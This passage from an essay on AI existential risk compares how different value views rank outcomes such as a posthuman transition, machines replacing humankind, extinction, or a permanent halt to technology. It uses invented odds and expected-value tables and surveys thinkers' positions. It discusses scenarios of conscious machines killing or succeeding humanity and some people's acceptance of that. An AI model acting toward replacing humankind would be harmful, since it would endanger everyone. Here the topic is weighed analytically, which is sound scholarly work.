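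| What happens | Animalism limited to *Homo sapiens* | Animalism extended to related organisms | Psychological account with functionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our descendants evolve into a new biological species with minds like ours | We are extinct | We continue | We continue |
| Everyone uploads and all human bodies are destroyed | We are extinct | We are extinct | We continue |
| Conscious machines kill every human and live on | We are extinct | We are extinct | Perhaps not all of us are gone |

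The last entry in the table follows from Sauchelli's reasoning, but it is hard to accept. The machines might have minds of the same general kind as ours, but none of them would be continuous with any of the people they had killed. If my neighbour survives a fire that kills me, it doesn't help me that we were both conscious. And if having the right kind of mind were enough to be one of us, intelligent aliens in another galaxy would be too, and we could not go extinct while they were alive. Sauchelli could avoid this by requiring that machines also have some suitable connection with us, but he would then have to specify it, as the animalist does for other species.

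Sauchelli doubts that any present-day AI system could be one of us, because he is not convinced that digital minds can have our kind of consciousness. If they cannot, the uploads in the table lack it too, and everyone who uploaded in the hope of living longer has died.

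## What each view would do about existential risk

People can agree about what might happen to humanity and still want opposite things, because they value the outcomes differently. The table shows, in simplified form, how each view ranks four possible outcomes. In A, humanity, including the people now alive, becomes posthuman. In B, conscious machines replace humankind and flourish. In C, nothing intelligent survives. In D, humankind survives, but its technology stops advancing for good.

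| Outcome | Growth of intelligence | Posthuman value | Human continuity | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Posthuman transition that includes present people | Success | Success | Good if changed descendants still count as humankind | Centuries of extra life |
| B. Flourishing machines replace humankind | Success | A small part of what was possible | Disaster | Early death, unless people live out their lives first |
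| C. Nothing survives | Disaster | Disaster | Disaster | Early death |
| D. Humankind survives but technology halts | Disaster | Disaster | Success | An ordinary lifespan |

Nobody ranks any outcome below C. But preventing "existential catastrophe" might mean preventing C and D, B and C, or all three. Someone who values only the growth of intelligence regards D as nearly as bad as an empty planet, and someone who values only human continuity thinks the same about B.

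Few people fit a single column. Max More wants both intelligence to grow and the same individuals to go on living, so he belongs partly in the first column and partly in the last. Derek Shiller would rank B above A if the machines lived better lives than posthumans and nobody had forced humankind to make way for them.

### A worked example

Suppose humanity has to choose between launching superintelligence now, delaying the launch for twenty years, and halting technology permanently. The odds below are invented.

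| Choice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Delay 20 years | 88% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Halt for good | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The delay gives researchers time to make the machines safer, so B becomes much less likely. C becomes slightly more likely, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the extra twenty years. Halting removes the danger from superintelligence but not the other dangers. If people gave up superintelligence and let other technologies advance, the remaining risk might be higher than 10 per cent, since Bostrom expects them to make the world more dangerous.

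To compare the choices, we need a score for each outcome. For the growth of intelligence, A and B score 1 and the others 0. For posthuman value, A scores 1, B scores 0.2, and the others 0. For human continuity, D scores 1, A scores 0.5, and the others 0. Launching now therefore has an expected posthuman value of

0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.75.

For the people now alive, the score is the number of years they can expect to live. As in Bostrom's simplest model, they get 1,400 years after a success and 40 without one. Assume also that B and C kill everyone at the moment of launch. Launching now then gives an average of 0.70 × 1,400, or 980 years. If everyone has a constant annual risk of death of one in forty, about 60.65 per cent of people survive a twenty-year delay, so waiting gives

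0.6065 × 0.88 × 1,400 ≈ 747 years,

plus an average of about 16 years lived during the delay, for a total of 763.

| View | Launch now | Delay 20 years | Halt for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of intelligence | **0.95** | 0.94 | 0 |
| Posthuman value | 0.75 | **0.89** | 0 |
| Human continuity | 0.35 | 0.44 | **0.90** |
| People now alive | **980 years** | 763 years | At most 40 years |

So four people who accepted the same odds would give three different recommendations. The example simplifies by treating the launch as a single event. Bostrom does the same in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though he says superintelligence might arrive through many small advances.

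### Which judgements decide the rankings

Someone who values only the growth of intelligence does not mind whether people or machines inherit the future. She slightly prefers to launch now, only because waiting raises the chance of C from 5 to 6 per cent. If waiting lowered it to 4 per cent instead, she would wait.

Her preference also depends on valuing the machines almost exactly as much as posthumans. Let b be the value of B when A is worth 1. Launching now is better than waiting only if

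0.70 + 0.25b > 0.88 + 0.06b,

which means that b must be more than about 0.95. Anyone who puts it lower should wait. It therefore makes no difference to the first two choices whether someone who cares about posthuman value gives B a score of 0.2 or 0.9.

The same calculation works for people who would welcome only the right kind of machine successor. If they think a worthy successor is as good as posthumanity and any other is worthless, b is the probability that the successor would be worthy. Daniel Faggella's conditions for worthiness include consciousness, which nobody can yet test for, so it would be hard for anyone to be 95 per cent sure that the first superintelligence met them. On these odds, his conditions favour delay, even though he would be glad to see the right machine take over.

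For someone who cares about posthuman value, the choice depends largely on how good a permanently human world would be. If she gave D a score of 0.5 instead of 0, halting would be worth 0.45, still only about half as much as delaying. She would prefer to halt only if she thought a human world was worth more than 99 per cent as much as a posthuman one.

The ranking for human continuity depends on whether posthumans would still count as humankind. A score of 0.5 for A might mean that posthumans would carry on only half of what matters about us, or that they have an even chance of counting as our continuation. If we raise the score to 1, launching now is worth 0.70, delaying 0.88 and halting 0.90. Halting is then only slightly better than delaying, and it would be worse if the risk of extinction after a halt were 13 per cent instead of 10. Two people who both want humankind to continue could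 therefore disagree about banning a technology because they disagree about whether posthumans would be part of humankind.

People who count only the interests of those now alive will never prefer a permanent halt on these odds, because it would give them an average of 40 years of life, compared with 763 if they launched at once. Their choice between launching and delaying depends more on death rates than on values. With a constant annual death risk of one in forty, they would prefer to wait if the same improvement in safety took less than about nine and a half years. They would also accept the full twenty-year delay if at least 78 per cent of people could expect to live through it. If the death rate stayed at its present 0.8 per cent a year, about 85 per cent would survive, and waiting would give an average of nearly 1,070 years. Both figures are lower in reality because the present population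 is ageing, but the case for launching at once is still much weaker than it appears in the table.

Whether B kills people immediately makes little difference. If machines let everyone live out an ordinary life before taking over, launching now would give an average of 990 years instead of 980.

### What people actually recommend

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, including the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He reports that they suggest creating a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" to help humanity do it safely. On this reading, they want to change the world through human enhancement and then superintelligence, rather than keep it as it is.

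Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Bostrom mainly in thinking that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose launching it now had a 1 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life and a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone. People now alive could expect an average of 14 more years from a launch and up to 40 from a halt. At those odds, even someone who cared only about living longer would support a ban.

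In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly, which gives much of the safety of a twenty-year delay in far less time. He thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over the final pause than over when the system becomes possible, which depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition.

He wants the pause to be short partly because the world might become more dangerous during it. Systems just short of superintelligence could help people make new biological weapons, run huge swarms of armed drones or start a major war. He thinks a sudden change in the death rate at that point would probably be an increase, since medical advances would take longer to lower it. When he doubles the death rate in his model, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter.

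The plan is for people who consider only the interests of those now alive. Anyone who also considered future generations, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, would accept a far longer delay for the same gain in safety. Both conclusions can be right because they answer different questions, but nobody can act on both.

People who look forward to machine successors often oppose restrictions on AI. Richard Sutton, for example, has warned against centralized control motivated by fear. But valuing machine successors gives little reason to oppose a delay. Even someone who cared only about the growth of intelligence would lose almost nothing by waiting twenty years, and would gain if the time helped prevent humans from going extinct without leaving machine successors. Sutton could still argue that centralized control is dangerous in itself, or that it would stop progress permanently.

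### Do people disagree about values or about odds?

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent researchers and technology executives. They used two language models to independently break each speaker's argument into premises, and a third to judge the results. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and look for "root" disagreements, those that did not depend on any earlier one.

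In the study's September 2026 revision, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 7,526 as conflicting. On average, only about 11 per cent of the root disagreements in a pair concerned values, while about 40 per cent concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent facts, and 4 per cent definitions.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody could control a superintelligence indefinitely. They have disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people would get a second chance after a failure. Both have treated human extinction as unacceptable.

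Values mattered more when guests talked about succession. Truong and colleagues grouped 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains of reasoning under the question of whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common optimistic argument was that AI would help people overcome other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument was that AI would make humans obsolete and become the dominant species.

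But some optimistic and pessimistic speakers made almost the same prediction. Four optimists argued that machines could carry life from Earth, or a human legacy, into space even if biological humans died. Two pessimists argued that machines could survive over cosmic timescales and humans could not, so the long-term future belonged to machines. Whether this outcome is good depends on what one wants to survive. Another guest thought extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because the AI would probably let the universe continue "doing something interesting". This view is very close to ranking B far above C. A pessimistic guest warned against replacing biological humans too soon, because unknown dangers could make the mistake impossible to correct.

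The study probably underestimates disagreement about values. In its first version, more than 90 per cent of the moral premises were unstated, and the language models had to supply them. In analysing one of Yampolskiy's arguments, for example, they added the premise that "humanity being destroyed is bad" and gave it a confidence score of 100. Yampolskiy surely believes this, but a guest who privately thought that machines could carry on everything of value might never say so on a podcast. The guests are also not a random sample of the public or of people who work on AI.

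Even so, it is good evidence that most public arguments about AI risk are about what will happen. Truong and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that research can help settle disputes about facts and causes, while disputes about values may need negotiation. Better evidence about whether a system is safe could bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer, but it would not help two people who agree that machines will replace us and disagree about whether to regret it.

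### How to act when unsure

Many people are drawn to more than one view. A woman might want herself and her parents to live for centuries, and also want humankind to continue after her. She could decide by weighting each view by how plausible she finds it and averaging the scores. She could divide the years by 1,400 to put them on the same scale as the other scores.

If she gave all four views equal weight, launching now would score 0.69, delaying 0.70 and halting 0.23. Delaying wins because it is at least second best on every view. But launching now would win if she gave more than about a third of the weight to people now alive and split the rest equally. Halting would win only if human continuity got more than about 63 per cent of the weight.

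The averages also depend on the common scale, which is hard to justify. Dividing by 1,400 treats the best outcome for present people as exactly as important as the best outcome for everyone who might ever live. If she counted people instead, she would be comparing eight billion with the 10²³ that Bostrom thought could live in the surrounding galaxies at one time. Views that count future people would then determine the result, even if she gave them only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

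Bostrom's moral parliament may avoid this, because each delegate has one vote, however large the numbers in that delegate's theory. If the four views had equal numbers of delegates, halting would lose three to one against either launching or delaying, and a vote between launching and delaying would be tied. But delegates can bargain. Those who care only about the growth of intelligence would lose just 0.01 by waiting, so they might vote for delay in return for something they wanted more, such as a promise that people would eventually let machines settle other star systems.

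On the original assumptions, the people now alive would lose 217 years, so their delegates would demand much more. The other delegates could offer to spend heavily on medicine that slows ageing and on better ways of preserving people who die during the delay. Delegates for human continuity could ask for a guarantee that anyone who wanted to could remain human and raise human children on a protected Earth.

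The parties could agree on some policies without bargaining. Suppose better protection against pandemics and nuclear war moved two percentage points of probability from C to A, whatever the launch date. This would be worth 0.02 each for the growth of intelligence and posthuman value, 0.01 for human continuity, and 28 years for present people if the launch happened now. Three of the parties would also welcome safety research that moved probability from B to A without delaying the launch, and the fourth, who cares only about intelligence, would have no reason to oppose it.

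They would find it much harder to agree about delay, because a woman who dies during it cannot benefit from the bargain later unless doctors have preserved her well enough to revive her. Better medicine might come too late for her even if it saves most people her age.

People can also support the same pause while disagreeing about whether it should end. Someone who cares about posthuman value wants twenty years of research and then a launch. She should prefer to launch now if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is more than about 16 per cent, because at that point the expected value of waiting falls to (1 − 0.16) × 0.89, or about 0.75. A supporter of human continuity who gives A a score of 0.5 would welcome a permanent pause. Both could vote for the same treaty today, but she would want a clause that made it expire, while he would want one that made it hard to lift.

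Supporters and opponents of a permanent halt to building superintelligence could not settle their disagreement by dividing up the world. People who want to become posthuman could leave the Earth to those who do not, but a permanent halt works only if everybody stops. If even one country built a superintelligence, everyone else would have to live with the result.
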